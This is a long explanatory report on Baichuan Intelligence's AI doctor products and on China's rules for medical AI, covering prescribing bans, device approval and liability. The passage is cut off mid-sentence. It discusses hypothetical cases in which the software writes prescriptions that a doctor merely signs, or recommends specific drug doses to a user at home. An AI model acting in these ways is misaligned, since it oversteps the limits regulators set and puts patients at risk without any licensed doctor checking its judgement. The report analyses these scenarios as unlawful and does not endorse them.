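# Chinese medical AI regulation and Baichuan Intelligence's plans for an AI doctor

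## What Baichuan wants to build and who regulates it

Baichuan Intelligence is a Beijing company that builds software it calls AI doctors, which question patients about their symptoms, suggest what may be wrong and follow up afterwards. Wang Xiaochuan founded it in 2023 to make general-purpose large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and in April 2025 the company dropped its other lines of business to focus on medicine. An AI doctor has no legal standing as a physician in China. Chinese rules bar AI from generating prescriptions automatically and from replacing physicians, while national policy encourages its use as a doctor's assistant. Baichuan's prospects therefore depend on how much of a doctor's work its software is allowed to do, which differs between software used by paediatricians and apps used by parents.

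### Wang's turn to medicine

Wang, who is 48, became known at Sogou, the company behind a well-known Chinese search engine, browser and text-input program. He took Sogou public in New York in 2017 and stepped down as its chief executive in 2021. According to *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* (2026), an account by the finance outlet 达摩财经 of how Baichuan lost its co-founders, Wang was already saying when he founded the company that he wanted to spend the next twenty years contributing to the life sciences and medicine. At the time he also had a much broader ambition, to trail OpenAI by one step in ideals and lead it by three in practical use.

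The decision to keep only the medical half of that programme seems to have been Wang's own. Nearly all his co-founders opposed it, since it meant giving up a large market and could set back the company's plans in the capital markets. The head of commercialisation left in December 2024, two more co-founders (one in charge of model development) in March 2025, and a technical co-founder in July 2025. In July 2026, 达摩财经 relayed market reports that the last of Wang's co-founders, co-president Ru Liyun, had also left.

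Wang thinks medicine offers a chance to add to the supply of doctors. In NetEase's *Wang Xiaochuan, Founder and CEO of Baichuan Intelligence*, he describes healthcare as the industry that best shows AI's potential to "create people" rather than tools. According to *中国顶级儿童医院，要造100万个AI儿科医生* (2026), a report in the Economic Observer newspaper (经济观察报), the idea took concrete form in 2024, when Ni Xin, the president of Beijing Children's Hospital, contacted him. Most of the hospital heads Wang had met wanted tools for their staff, but Ni won him over by proposing that the two of them build a million AI paediatricians.

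Ni's reasons come from a shortage of trusted doctors outside Beijing. When he took over the hospital more than a decade ago, 70% of its patients came from outside the city because they did not trust the care at home. Some rural parents slept in the corridors because they could not afford a cheap hotel. Ni has since sent specialists to partner hospitals, but he has 1,032 doctors, close to 300 experts are away in an average month, and more hospitals keep asking for help. Software can stay at a hospital after a visiting expert goes home, and one system can see many patients at once.

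### The models

Underneath everything Baichuan offers is a series of language models with extra medical training.

- M1 began the series. Baichuan describes the aim from M1 onwards as getting a model from answering exam questions to seeing patients.
- M2 came with an improved patient simulator, as NetEase reported. A later version, M2 Plus, was for doctors: Pandaily's *Baichuan releases “M2Plus”, an Evidence-Augmented Medical Model* (2025) describes a "ChatGPT for doctors" that gives evidence-based answers through an app, with an interface for outside developers.
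- M3 appeared in January 2026, and M3 Plus followed within weeks. The addition in M3 Plus, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model M3 Plus with “Evidence Anchoring” Technology* (2026), was a link from each medical conclusion to the paragraph in the research paper that supports it.
- M4, which Baichuan showed in May 2026 and formally released in June with a research team from Tsinghua University, adds longer questioning of the patient and a memory that spans a whole illness.

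M4 is the model that comes closest to behaving like a doctor. *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (杨, 2026) relays Baichuan's own announcement, in which the company complains that general chatbots ask a question or two and then hurry to a conclusion. M4 keeps asking questions and tries to rule out emergencies first, because "a tight chest and occasional palpitations" may be anxiety or the start of a heart attack. A separate control layer, Baichuan-Harness, lets the model decide when to ask another question, search the medical literature or call up the patient's history. The layer is also supposed to block actions that break clinical norms or access data the model isn't authorized to see.

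In one of Baichuan's examples, a user's foot began to hurt late at night. Over ten rounds, M4's questions covered which toe hurt, how long it had hurt, whether there had been an injury, whether the user had been drinking and whether earlier tests had found high uric acid. M4 then flagged possible acute gout, advised a visit to a hospital rheumatology department and put the history on a card for the user to take along. A doctor there questioned the user again, ran tests and confirmed gout. Baichuan chose this case itself, so it is weak evidence of how often M4 is right in similar cases.

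### Baixiaoyi, and whether it prescribes

Baixiaoyi is the version for the public, used by patients and the relatives who look after them. Baichuan launched it in May 2026 as an "AI family doctor", available as an app and as a bot in the messaging service WeChat. The Chinese App Store listing, Baichuan's *百小医*, describes what it does before and after a visit to the doctor. Before the visit, the user describes symptoms and gets a first assessment, including whether to see a doctor, which department to register with and what to ask there. Afterwards, the app explains the diagnosis and the doctor's instructions on how to take the medicine, what to avoid eating and when to go back for a check. It also interprets test reports, compares treatment options and helps users manage high blood pressure, diabetes and high blood lipids over the long term.

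An English version of an interview that Wang gave in May 2026 goes further, saying that Baixiaoyi can "provide prescriptions", although the same article elsewhere refers to prescription analysis. Only the second description fits the Chinese listing, whose functions include explaining a prescription that a doctor has already written but not writing one. The listing also carries a disclaimer that the AI's answers are for reference and cannot replace diagnosis and treatment by medical professionals. The English phrase is therefore not sound evidence that Baixiaoyi prescribes.

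### The work with hospitals

Hospitals use Baichuan's AI paediatrician with a doctor present. Baichuan developed it with Beijing Children's Hospital, which began using it in March 2025. The hospital supplied and labelled decades of anonymised patient records, and some 300 of its specialists explained to the engineers how they reason through a case. Baichuan trained the model, and the Economic Observer (经济观察报) reported that the computing alone cost more than 100 million yuan. By June 2026 more than 30 medical institutions had installed it, including the maternal and child health hospital in Weinan, a city 60 kilometres from Xi'an. Doctors there take turns in an AI clinic where they must use the system, and the clinic saw 5,732 patients between January and the end of May.

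The device has two screens. In its first version, the child's family talks to the AI while the doctor waits for its diagnosis and advice. The doctor can also consult the AI directly. Zu Huawei, a paediatrician at a private hospital in Beijing, had a patient with a sandpaper-like rash that suggested scarlet fever, but the blood results did not quite fit. He typed in the findings, and the AI replied that infection with mycoplasma, a type of bacterium, can cause a similar rash. Zu ordered a test for it, which came back positive. Doctors still do the prescribing.

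Doctors found the first version too slow. Some who could normally see 60 patients in a morning saw only 30 with it, and some parents objected that they had come to see a doctor, not chat with a machine. Beijing Children's Hospital is now trying out a second version that doesn't ask questions. It listens to the conversation between doctor and family and shows prompts on the screen. If a parent mentions a fever, for example, it lists related symptoms for the doctor to consider. This is a sensible fix, and clinics seem to want a good tool for the paediatricians they have, but it is a step back from Ni and Wang's original goal of creating paediatricians.

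Baichuan has a similar project in cancer care with the National Cancer Center and the Cancer Hospital of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences. *百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力* (2026), a short item by the business news group Yicai (第一财经), said in July that the cancer and paediatric systems were both being validated in real clinical settings.

### Where the money might come from

Baichuan's plans are not yet a proven business. 达摩财经, drawing on Wang's interviews, lists three groups that might pay: patients, for extra services beyond Baixiaoyi; drug companies, for AI that follows patients through a course of medication and helps the drug work as it should; and hospitals, for help attracting patients, bringing them back for follow-up and getting them to stick to treatment.

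The patient route is the most crowded. Wang has said that Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot, handles more than 20 million health queries a day. 健闻咨询's *每天2000多万人在豆包上“看病”，大厂们的医疗Chatbots靠什么赢？* (2026) puts visits to all of China's hospitals at a little over 10 million a day. The piece is an interview with Zhang Chao, whose company Zuoshou Yisheng has worked on medical AI since 2015. Zhang thinks the contest over answering questions is already lost. He estimates that for 80 to 90 per cent of ordinary people's health questions, a specialist model's answer is not much different from a general one's, and he thinks people will not open a separate app to get it. Baichuan would dispute this, since it says M4 outscores the leading general models on medical tests. Wang wants a product that patients applaud and experts approve of, and he distinguishes it from Afu, the health assistant of the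 Alibaba affiliate Ant, which he regards as a broad wellness service that relies on Ant's existing traffic.

Zhang advises specialist companies either to build models of how illnesses develop or to provide the services that follow a user's question. He sees telling someone that a drug might suit them as only knowledge, and thinks the service worth paying for includes getting a doctor to review the case, passing on the prescription, settling the insurance payment and delivering the medicine. If he is right, a company like Baichuan has a commercial incentive to move from general advice into the part of medicine that China regulates most closely.

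### Who regulates what

China has no single law on medical AI, and its statutes do not define a "healthcare AI system". According to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide by the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners, each authority uses its existing powers to regulate the part of a product that falls within its remit.

| Authority | What it supervises | Where it meets Baichuan |
|---|---|---|
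| National Health Commission (NHC), with local health commissions | Medical institutions and doctors, including their use of AI | How a hospital uses the AI paediatrician; whether an online service amounts to treating patients |
| National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) | Medical devices, including software: registration, technical review, monitoring after sale | Whether a Baichuan product counts as a device and needs approval |
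| Cyberspace Administration of China, with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Generative AI services for the public, cybersecurity, data compliance | Baixiaoyi as a public chatbot that handles health data |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Advertising | What Baichuan may promise about an "AI family doctor" |

The Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry lead joint enforcement campaigns, but Chambers notes that in practice they defer to specialist authorities such as the NMPA on healthcare. One product can fall under several of these bodies. If a county hospital installs the AI paediatrician, the health commission oversees how the hospital's doctors use it and the NMPA oversees the software itself, and satisfying one regulator does not satisfy the other.

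So far, though, the AI paediatrician has been held back mainly by payment rules. These fall to the National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public health insurance and is not in the table. A device costs tens of thousands of yuan plus a yearly maintenance fee, and a hospital cannot charge for using it, because AI has no billing item or medical insurance code. Ni told 经济观察报 that he had slowed the rollout mainly for lack of money, and he has asked the administration to create a charge for it. He said hospitals cannot currently charge even a registration fee for seeing the AI.

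### Consultation and treatment

The most important distinction for Baixiaoyi is between health consultation and internet diagnosis and treatment, which can look identical on a phone. Health consultation is general health information or advice that stops short of diagnosis and treatment. Internet diagnosis and treatment is a regulated medical activity in which a licensed medical institution treats a patient online through doctors registered with it. Only internet diagnosis and treatment can result in a formal diagnosis or a valid prescription.

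A single app can offer both health consultation and diagnosis or treatment. 健客医生, an online medical platform that advertises more than 200,000 practising doctors, lets patients on a follow-up visit obtain prescriptions and have the drugs delivered. Its disclaimer also says that the doctors' "health consultation" answers are no basis for diagnosis or treatment and cannot replace seeing a doctor in person. This is the company's wording, not a legal definition, but it illustrates how the standing of an answer can differ even when a qualified physician writes it in both cases. If a physician's reply can count as consultation, then making software as knowledgeable as a physician does not by itself turn its answers into diagnosis or treatment.

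Baichuan describes its products both as consultation and as diagnosis and treatment. Baixiaoyi's disclaimer describes the product as consultation. The M4 announcement that 杨 relays calls the model a medical agent that can independently complete continuous diagnosis and treatment, using the same Chinese word, *zhenliao*, that appears in the name of the regulated activity. The gout case falls between the two. Telling people in general that big toe pain with high uric acid often means gout is clearly information. But questioning one person for ten rounds and then naming gout as the likely cause is much closer to what a doctor does at a first visit, even if the model then advises the person to see a doctor. A disclaimer shows how the company would like a regulator to classify such an exchange, but it doesn't change the output the patient receives.

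The AI paediatrician largely avoids this problem because its patients are already in a licensed institution, where a doctor makes the diagnosis. Baixiaoyi's users may be at home with no doctor involved. In that case, if the app goes beyond consultation, no licensed person is providing the treatment.

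## What the AI may do and what a doctor must do

China's limits on medical AI began as rules for online clinics. The NHC and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued the *Regulatory Rules for Internet Diagnosis and Treatment (Trial)* in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. Only three of the 41 articles mention AI, and one of those encourages provinces to use it to spot bad practice. The other two determine most of what an AI doctor can do inside a licensed online service.

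### The national rules

Article 13 requires doctors to prove their identity before seeing a patient online and to provide the service themselves. Other people and AI software may not impersonate or replace them. Article 21 requires the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription, and strictly forbids using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

An October 2021 draft of Article 13 required only that the doctor personally "receive" the patient. The final version requires the doctor personally to provide the diagnosis and treatment. Gu, Li and You (2022), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, argue that this change brings every step of the visit under the article, including the diagnosis. On their reading, a clinic can't have a doctor greet the patient and then leave the diagnosis to software. This is a law firm's interpretation, not a ruling, but it explains why the drafters changed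 the verb.

The same lawyers think the prescription ban added nothing, since older rules already required a physician to prescribe. They read it as a response to abuses in which software produced prescriptions automatically or sellers handed over medicine before obtaining a prescription. They also think the same principle applies offline, so AI can inform a doctor's decision but cannot prescribe in the doctor's place. If so, the AI paediatrician in a county hospital faces much the same limit as an online clinic, even though the 2022 rules don't cover in-person visits.

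Neither article defines "replace" or "automatically generate". A doctor who asks M4 for its view and then writes a prescription is clearly using it as a reference. But if M4 fills in the drug, the dose and the number of days, and an online doctor signs after a few seconds, the doctor has formally issued a prescription that the software wrote. The rules don't settle whether this breaks the ban. They do require institutions to keep the medical record for at least 15 years and the chat, audio and video for at least three, and to give the provincial supervision platform access to their data. Gu, Li and You expect these requirements to help regulators find machine-written prescriptions.

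Many of the tightest limits come from general rules for online care, the *Measures for the Administration of Internet Diagnosis and Treatment (Trial)* of 2018, rather than from AI regulation. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026) still lists the Measures as the governing text. A medical institution must have internet diagnosis and treatment added to its licence before offering it, and its doctors need three years of independent clinical experience. An online prescription needs the doctor's electronic signature and a pharmacist's check, and it cannot include narcotic or psychotropic drugs. For a child under six, the doctor must also confirm that a guardian and a physician in the relevant specialty are with the child, which complicates any plan to offer AI paediatrics at home.

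The 2018 measures ban first visits online. A patient must already have a diagnosis of a common or chronic disease from a physical institution, and the online doctor may only follow up that same diagnosis. Under the 2022 rules, the patient must provide records of that diagnosis, and the doctor must stop and send the patient to a physical institution if the visit turns out to be a first one. Since no physician may diagnose a new patient online, M4 could not lawfully do so even if China dropped both AI clauses and registered it as a physician.

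Shu Ting, one of the main drafters of the 2022 rules, told Yao, a reporter for the newspaper 健康报, that every law and standard for hospitals also applies to online care, and that new technology is no excuse for breaking them.

### Beijing's draft and the other provinces

Beijing, where Baichuan is based, published its own draft rules in August 2023, and the press reported them largely as a new ban on AI prescriptions. Cao wrote in *Beijing to limit use of generative AI in online healthcare activities* that it would be the first time a local government explicitly limited generative AI in healthcare since the central government's restrictions of 2022. The national ban had already applied in Beijing for a year and a half. The national rules also require each province to write implementing measures, which explains much of the overlap. Global Times' *Beijing to further regulate online medical services,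 prohibit AI generated prescriptions* (2023) did note that the clause against replacing doctors matched the national one.

Other parts of the 41-article draft came from earlier rules. *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions* (Liang, 2023) listed the requirement that online doctors have three years of clinical practice among the draft's provisions. *Beijing to Toughen Rules on Online Diagnosis and Treatment, Ban AI-Generated Prescriptions* (Zhang, 2023) also reported the pharmacist's check. Both requirements date from the 2018 measures, and the periods for keeping records come from the 2022 rules.

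According to Fineline Cube's *Beijing Drafts Regulations for Internet Diagnosis and Treatment, Prohibits AI Prescriptions*, the draft does not cover health information services that go beyond diagnosis and treatment, such as guiding patients around the system, booking appointments and looking up reports. Other national rules would govern those. Much of what Baixiaoyi does before a visit resembles these services, particularly advising patients on which department to register with. But the clause concerns services that medical institutions offer on their own platforms. It also doesn't mention software that names a likely disease, and interpreting a report goes further than looking one up.

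It is unclear whether Beijing adopted a final text, or when and with what changes. The press accounts date from the consultation, which ran until 16 September 2023. Anyone relying on a rule specific to Beijing would need the adopted document first. The uncertainty matters little for the two AI clauses, since the national versions bind institutions in Beijing either way.

Other provinces have also applied the national rules locally. Fujian adopted its implementing measures in February 2024, two years after the national rules. In February 2025 Hunan's health authorities prohibited prescriptions generated by AI "and other automated methods". Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025) presented this as a response to healthcare providers' rush into generative AI. It may have been, but the national rules had already banned such prescriptions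 three years earlier. Hunan's statement also required online providers to route electronic prescriptions through the province's medical insurance prescription centre, where the authorities can check them.

### Policy that promotes AI

While the provinces were repeating the ban, the NHC was encouraging hospitals to use more AI. In November 2024 it and two other health agencies issued a reference guide to 84 uses of AI in healthcare, public health, the health industry, and medical teaching and research. They include support for reading scans, help for general practitioners, outpatient triage and taking a patient's history before the visit. The guide only suggests uses to try, and each must still satisfy any rules that apply to the product and the institution.

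The 2025 Implementation Opinions, which the NHC and four other bodies published a year later, set targets for 2027 and 2030. By 2027, medical institutions should widely use AI that assists primary care, specialist decisions and services for patients. By 2030, AI assistance should cover nearly all primary care, and hospitals of the second tier and above should generally use AI to help read images and support clinical decisions. Both targets are for AI that assists (*fuzhu*), and the 2030 target does not require software that sees patients by itself. A clinic could meet it in full with the second version of Baichuan's paediatric system, which listens and prompts.

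Hospitals under pressure from these policies to adopt AI are more likely to buy it. But a policy target cannot license anyone to treat patients, and a company that cites the Opinions as permission to do so has misread them.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians Law; Basic Healthcare and Health Promotion Law | People who practise medicine; anyone running a medical institution | Statutes, with penalties |
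| 2018 measures and 2022 rules | Medical institutions and their staff | Binding conditions for online care |
| Provincial measures, such as Fujian's | Institutions in the province | Binding locally |
| Beijing's draft of August 2023 | Institutions in Beijing | None as a draft |
| 2024 guide | Health authorities and institutions | Suggests uses |
| 2025 Implementation Opinions | Health authorities and institutions | Sets policy goals |

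The 2022 rules rank below statutes and formal ministerial regulations, and under China's Administrative Penalty Law a document of that rank cannot create penalties. Article 35 therefore says violations are handled under the Physicians Law and other legislation. Local texts rest on the same statutes. For example, the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Measures of Shanghai Municipality for the Administration of Internet Hospitals* (2024) list both laws in the table as part of their legal basis.

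### Whether the rules reach an app company

Baixiaoyi belongs to a technology company, while the 2022 rules apply to the supervision of medical institutions. Article 13 names AI software but places the related duties on institutions, doctors and health authorities, and Article 35 covers violations by institutions and medical staff. This does not necessarily exempt a company that talks directly to patients, with no clinic involved, from the whole regulatory scheme.

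The app can fall outside the rules for licensed providers only as long as it stays within consultation. The 2018 measures reserve internet diagnosis and treatment for licensed institutions, so any other company that provides them is practising without a licence. The law firm Guantao's *互联网诊疗监管拉开序幕* likewise describes the 2018 documents as binding on anyone who provides medical services over the internet.

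The detailed rules under China's Regulations on the Administration of Medical Institutions define diagnosis and treatment roughly as using examinations, drugs, devices or surgery to judge what disease a person has and to cure or relieve it. Baichuan could argue that a chat does not count as an examination, nor a suggestion as a judgement. A health commission could answer that doctors make many judgements by asking questions, and that M4 was built to do the same.

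In the M4 announcement that 杨 relays, Baichuan boasts that once the model knows a person's full history, its judgement fits that individual instead of being a generic answer. This is an attractive product feature, but it helps the commission because it is close to the opposite of general health information.

Two statutes are relevant if an app crosses the line into practising medicine. The Physicians Law bars people from practising as doctors without registration. A non-physician who does so is ordered to stop, has the gains confiscated, and is fined two to ten times their amount. The Basic Healthcare and Health Promotion Law punishes running a medical institution without a licence with a fine of five to twenty times the gains. The second offence seems to fit Baichuan better, because a company can run an unlicensed medical service, whereas software is not a person who could register as a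 doctor. Still, the legislators had unqualified healers and back-street clinics in mind, and neither statute addresses chatbots.

Baichuan would probably worry less about the fines than about an order to stop, which would cost it far more. Both laws treat gains below 10,000 yuan as 10,000, so the minimum fine for a free app would be 20,000 yuan under the Physicians Law and 50,000 yuan under the other law.

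Baichuan could lawfully take part in treatment by partnering with a hospital. Under the *Measures for the Administration of Internet Hospitals (Trial)*, also from 2018, a physical hospital can build an online platform with an outside company, staff it with its own doctors and doctors registered elsewhere, and register it as an internet hospital. An applicant can also set up a separate internet hospital that relies on a physical one if the two sign a cooperation agreement. Baichuan could supply the software in either arrangement. The service could then treat follow-up patients, but the clauses against replacing doctors and generating prescriptions would apply in full. Without a partner, Baichuan faces fewer rules about how to run a consultation but has no right to treat anyone.

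### The gout case, step by step

Baichuan's example of the user with foot pain at night shows how these rules apply to one patient. The company's account ends with the referral and the hospital's confirmation of gout, so the last two steps below, on drugs and prescriptions, are hypothetical.

**Software may ask questions.** No rule stops it from asking someone which toe hurts or whether they have been drinking. The NHC's 2024 guide includes history-taking before a visit among its suggested uses, and the card that M4 prepared for the hospital fits that purpose. Legal questions arise only from what the software does with the answers.

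It is unclear whether naming gout as the likely cause counts as consultation or diagnosis. In Baichuan's favour, M4 gave only a suspicion and left the diagnosis to a hospital doctor, but it based that suspicion on one person's answers, much as a doctor would. The referral probably matters a lot. If M4 had told the user "you have gout" without referring them to a doctor, it would be hard to defend calling that consultation.

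Another case in the same announcement is harder for Baichuan. An elderly parent mentioned in a family conversation that walking a single lap now left them breathless. M4 linked this to the parent's long-term health records, flagged a possible early risk of heart failure and recommended seeing a doctor promptly. Hospital tests later supported this assessment. The warning was plainly valuable, but it resembles a family doctor's monitoring of a patient much more than an answer to a health question.

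**The AI may send the user to a rheumatology clinic.** The 2022 rules require the same of a human doctor online. The account doesn't mention an earlier gout diagnosis, so this would have been a first visit for an internet hospital, and its doctor would have had to stop and direct the user to a physical institution. M4 gave the same advice after asking more questions. Telling the user that the foot could wait and no doctor was needed would have been riskier, because M4 would have been making a medical judgement that nobody was going to check.

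**It is unclear whether M4 may recommend a drug, and doing so for a particular patient is probably forbidden.** In this hypothetical case, M4 could explain that doctors often treat acute gout with anti-inflammatory drugs or colchicine, as any health website might. But telling this user to take a certain dose of colchicine tonight would mean choosing a treatment for one patient, and colchicine is a prescription drug in China. The rules on internet diagnosis don't mention recommendations as such, so a regulator would have to argue that the advice amounted to treatment. Article 21 does explicitly forbid providing medicine to patients before a prescription exists.

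**Issuing a prescription, a hypothetical case, would be forbidden.** An app on its own has no authority to prescribe, and internet hospitals may not issue automatic prescriptions. The ban on first visits would block this prescription even if a human doctor wrote it. In Utah, by contrast, AI could already renew existing prescriptions before October 2026, when a state-approved pilot began letting software from Nolla Health issue new ones for acne without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve the new prescriptions for the first 100 patients ("Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

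Once the hospital has confirmed gout, the user can show the record to a doctor at an internet hospital, if it offers follow-up for the disease. The doctor can prescribe online and, once a pharmacist has checked the prescription, have the medicine delivered. M4 could organize the history for that doctor and suggest what to consider, but the doctor would still have to choose the drug and write the prescription.

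## Software approval and liability for harm

A hospital has to know whether Baichuan's AI paediatrician is legally a medical device before buying it. The software's legal status determines which approval it needs and whom the parents can sue if it harms a child.

### When software is a device

The NMPA's 2021 *Guiding Principles for the Classification and Definition of AI-based Medical Software Products* set the test for whether software is a medical device. Software counts as a device if it has a medical purpose and its core function is to process or analyse medical device data, such as a CT image or a heart trace. Software that works on other material does not count. The principles' examples of such material are patients' own accounts of their symptoms and the conclusions of test reports.

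This test favors chatbots. In the gout case, M4 worked only from what the user typed, so under the wording of the principles the exchange involved no device data, even though M4 named a disease. Baichuan's position would be much weaker if a user uploaded a raw heart trace or a photo of a rash. The NMPA's later review guidelines treat even a skin photo from an ordinary camera as device data when software uses it to diagnose skin disease.

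The NMPA wrote the test when most medical AI read scans, and may well revise it now that a model can reach a diagnosis from conversation alone. The test also does not affect whether an app practises medicine without a licence, which depends on what the service does for the patient.

The same test could keep the AI paediatrician outside the device rules as long as it relies on conversation and on results that a doctor types in. A version that took images or readings directly from hospital equipment would be much harder to exempt.

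### Class II or Class III

Provincial regulators register Class II devices, and the NMPA registers Class III. In one passage, Chambers puts AI that assists decisions in Class III, but in another it puts diagnostic software that offers only clinical support in Class II.

The two accounts rest on different documents. The 2021 principles cover low-maturity algorithms, those not yet on the market or not fully proven safe and effective. Such software is Class III if it helps with decisions, for example by judging a lesion or advising on medication, and Class II if it only processes or measures data. For mature algorithms, the NMPA applies its older device catalogue, under which software that only suggests a diagnosis can be Class II.

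It would be hard to argue that a language model suggesting diagnoses for children is mature in this sense, so if one of Baichuan's products counts as a device, it is most likely Class III. Calling it "assistive" would not lower the class. Chambers notes that companies often use the label anyway because Class III approval takes longer.

Developers must normally submit a clinical evaluation, a description of the algorithm, and evidence about the training data and the model's performance. These requirements put language models at a disadvantage. Zhu Shida, a deputy general manager at the genetics company BGI, told Xinhua that when products fail to get registered, it is usually because nobody can make the algorithm's reasoning transparent (杨, 2026, *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（下）*).

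A hospital can ask Baichuan for a registration number and check it against the NMPA's public database. The certificate has to match the intended use, since approval to measure something on an X-ray would not cover suggesting a diagnosis.

### Updates to a registered model

Registration applies to the software that the regulator reviewed. If a model keeps learning from patient data, it gradually diverges from that version and may get worse at some tasks while improving at others. The NMPA's review guidelines therefore require developers to turn off continuous learning or confine it to research, unless they have separate approval for it. According to Chambers, a developer must test any self-learned update, apply to change the registration where the rules require it, and wait for the NMPA's approval before using the update clinically.

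Retraining M4 on a year of clinic records would change the model and so fall under this rule. M4's memory of a patient's illness may not, because it adds information to a conversation and need not change the model.

Baichuan released three models in the first half of 2026. It could keep updating Baixiaoyi at that pace as long as the app stays outside the device rules. A registered AI paediatrician would probably have to stay on an older model while the NMPA reviewed the next one. Patients would be worse off during the wait if the new model is better, but without a review the company could replace the software behind a child's diagnosis without an outside check.

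### Three ways to market

| Route | Approval | Who makes the decision | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app presented as information | No device registration while it works only from what users report; rules on public generative AI services apply | The user, who chooses whether to act on the answer | Users or drug companies |
| Tool for hospital doctors | Depends on its data and function; a doctor's presence does not exempt it | The doctor | The hospital, from its own budget |
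| Registered device | Probably Class III, with NMPA approval for significant changes | The doctor | The hospital; public insurance only through a charge it recognises |

The hospital routes overlap, because a tool for doctors may turn out to need registration. Using an unregistered Class II or Class III device can lead to confiscation, fines or an order to suspend business.

Reports conflict on whether public insurance covers AI-assisted diagnosis. Chambers, last updated in August 2026, states that the public system does not reimburse any AI healthcare products. Two months earlier, 杨's Xinhua report said that insurance covered AI-assisted diagnosis in a few areas, and that in April the National Healthcare Security Administration had added some of it to the Class B list of partly covered items.

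The same Xinhua report suggests how both could be true. Wu Mingjian, general manager of the diagnostics company Maccura (迈克生物), complains that the latest pricing guide for laboratory tests doesn't let hospitals charge separately for AI. The administration's 2024 radiology guide similarly lets hospitals charge the usual price for a scan that AI helped to read, but not add a second fee. Insurance can therefore pay for an examination that uses AI, but the hospital earns nothing extra for having bought the software. On this reading, Chambers is right about the software itself but overgeneralizes about examinations that use it.

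Neither arrangement helps Baichuan much. Its paediatric system assists with consultations rather than scans or blood tests and, as Ni complained, has no billing item. Registering the system as a device would not create one, because a separate agency decides pricing.

### When a doctor follows bad advice

If the AI paediatrician suggests a viral rash, the doctor agrees, and the child turns out to have scarlet fever, the parents would usually claim for medical damage liability. Under the Civil Code they would sue the hospital, which pays for harm caused by its staff's fault. They would have to prove a wrongful act, harm, a causal link between the two, and fault, which Chambers considers the hardest of the four.

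The hospital could not defend itself by blaming the AI. Staff must check the software's conclusion against the medical standards of the time, and no safe harbour protects doctors who relied on AI. The parents could also use the software's log against a doctor who ignored the AI, for example one who dismissed scarlet fever without an examination after the screen had listed it.

Suppliers are comfortable with this arrangement. Wang Shirui, who runs the online medical company 未来医生, told 杨 that final responsibility lies with the doctor who sees the patient. JD Health, the healthcare arm of the retailer JD, also considered doctors responsible if they adopt wrong information from its AI. Under supply contracts, hospitals typically accept responsibility for the final diagnosis, and some must carry insurance against AI errors. Such a contract can settle whether the hospital or the supplier pays,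 but it cannot remove a patient's claim against either.

Zhang Peng, a vice-president of Zhujiang Hospital in Guangzhou, calls liability a grey area. He says that when something goes wrong, the cause may be the AI, a doctor who failed to check it, or a badly designed workflow, and that the law does not clearly assign responsibility among them.

He is right about the division of blame, though the parents' claim against a careless hospital is fairly secure. It remains unclear how much checking is enough. 法治日报's *【法治舆情】厘清AI诊疗的法治边界*, a November 2026 round-up of press commentary, relays calls for rules on how, and how carefully, a doctor must verify an AI's output. The round-up followed a public row over a video of a doctor consulting an AI while treating a patient with high blood pressure.

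Yang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Legal Risk Assessment and Prevention in Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Health Care* (2025) that doctors lose most of the efficiency AI offers if they recheck every suggestion. The version of Baichuan's paediatric system that listens and prompts the doctor should save time, but a doctor can check a wrong prompt far more easily than notice a missing one.

### When the software is defective

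The parents could also sue over the software. Product liability does not depend on fault, so they would need to prove a defect, harm and causation, but not that Baichuan had been careless. According to Chambers, a healthcare AI system is highly likely to count as a product, since Chinese law defines products mainly by whether they are made for sale and does not require a physical form.

To find a defect, courts first look for a breach of technical standards. If there is none, experts examine whether an obvious improvement to the algorithm could have prevented the harm. Failing to give a necessary warning can also be a defect.

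If the software is a medical device, the patient may claim against the developer, the seller or the hospital, and a hospital that pays can recover the money from the developer. If it is an ordinary product, the hospital is generally liable for a defect only if it caused the defect. Device status therefore lets a family in Weinan claim against a local hospital when they would otherwise have to pursue a technology company in Beijing. It also gives hospitals a good reason to ask Baichuan for an indemnity.

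Many cases would involve both a flawed model and a hurried doctor. Yang and colleagues propose that the supplier and the hospital should then be jointly liable to the patient, and later divide the compensation between themselves with the help of an expert committee. This is not current law, but it is a good proposal because the patient would not have to work out which of two better-informed parties made the mistake.

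The Supreme People's Court has a rule for a similar problem in assisted driving. As Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained to 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), the driver, producer and seller each pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if nobody can separate the shares. A court could apply the same reasoning to a doctor and an AI. But the patient is a third party, and splitting the claim would leave the patient to collect from each liable party separately.

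### What the patient has to prove

The patient bears most of the burden of proof in claims against both developers and hospitals. Chambers adds that AI diagnosis is "not yet a 'black box'", so experts can always examine its logic. This may be true of older software with a narrow task, but it is hard to accept for large language models, and it conflicts with Zhu's account of why registrations fail.

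The Civil Code presumes that a hospital was at fault if it broke laws or treatment rules, or if it concealed, lost or forged the medical records. A patient harmed by a prescription that software wrote in breach of the ban on AI prescriptions could try to use this presumption, but would still have to prove causation.

The court's new guidance on evidence may matter more in practice. In *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains that judges can gather or preserve evidence that a party cannot obtain for reasons outside its control. If the company holding the electronic data refuses to hand it over without good reason, the court may presume that the other side's claim is true. For a Baixiaoyi user, the relevant records would include the full conversation, the model version and what the control layer did.

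### Whether a chatbot's bad advice is a product defect

A user at home has no doctor or hospital to sue, so any compensation depends on a claim against Baichuan. The user must prove fault if Baixiaoyi is a service, but not if it is a product.

The Supreme People's Court issued its *Opinions on Lawfully Trying Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* on 7 September 2026, a month after the Chambers guide came out. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* describes the 24-article document as judicial policy, not legislation or a formal interpretation of law. The Opinions create no new liability, but lower courts will follow them in practice.

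Under Article 3, fault liability applies unless a law expressly provides for no-fault liability or presumed fault. Judges assessing fault consider:

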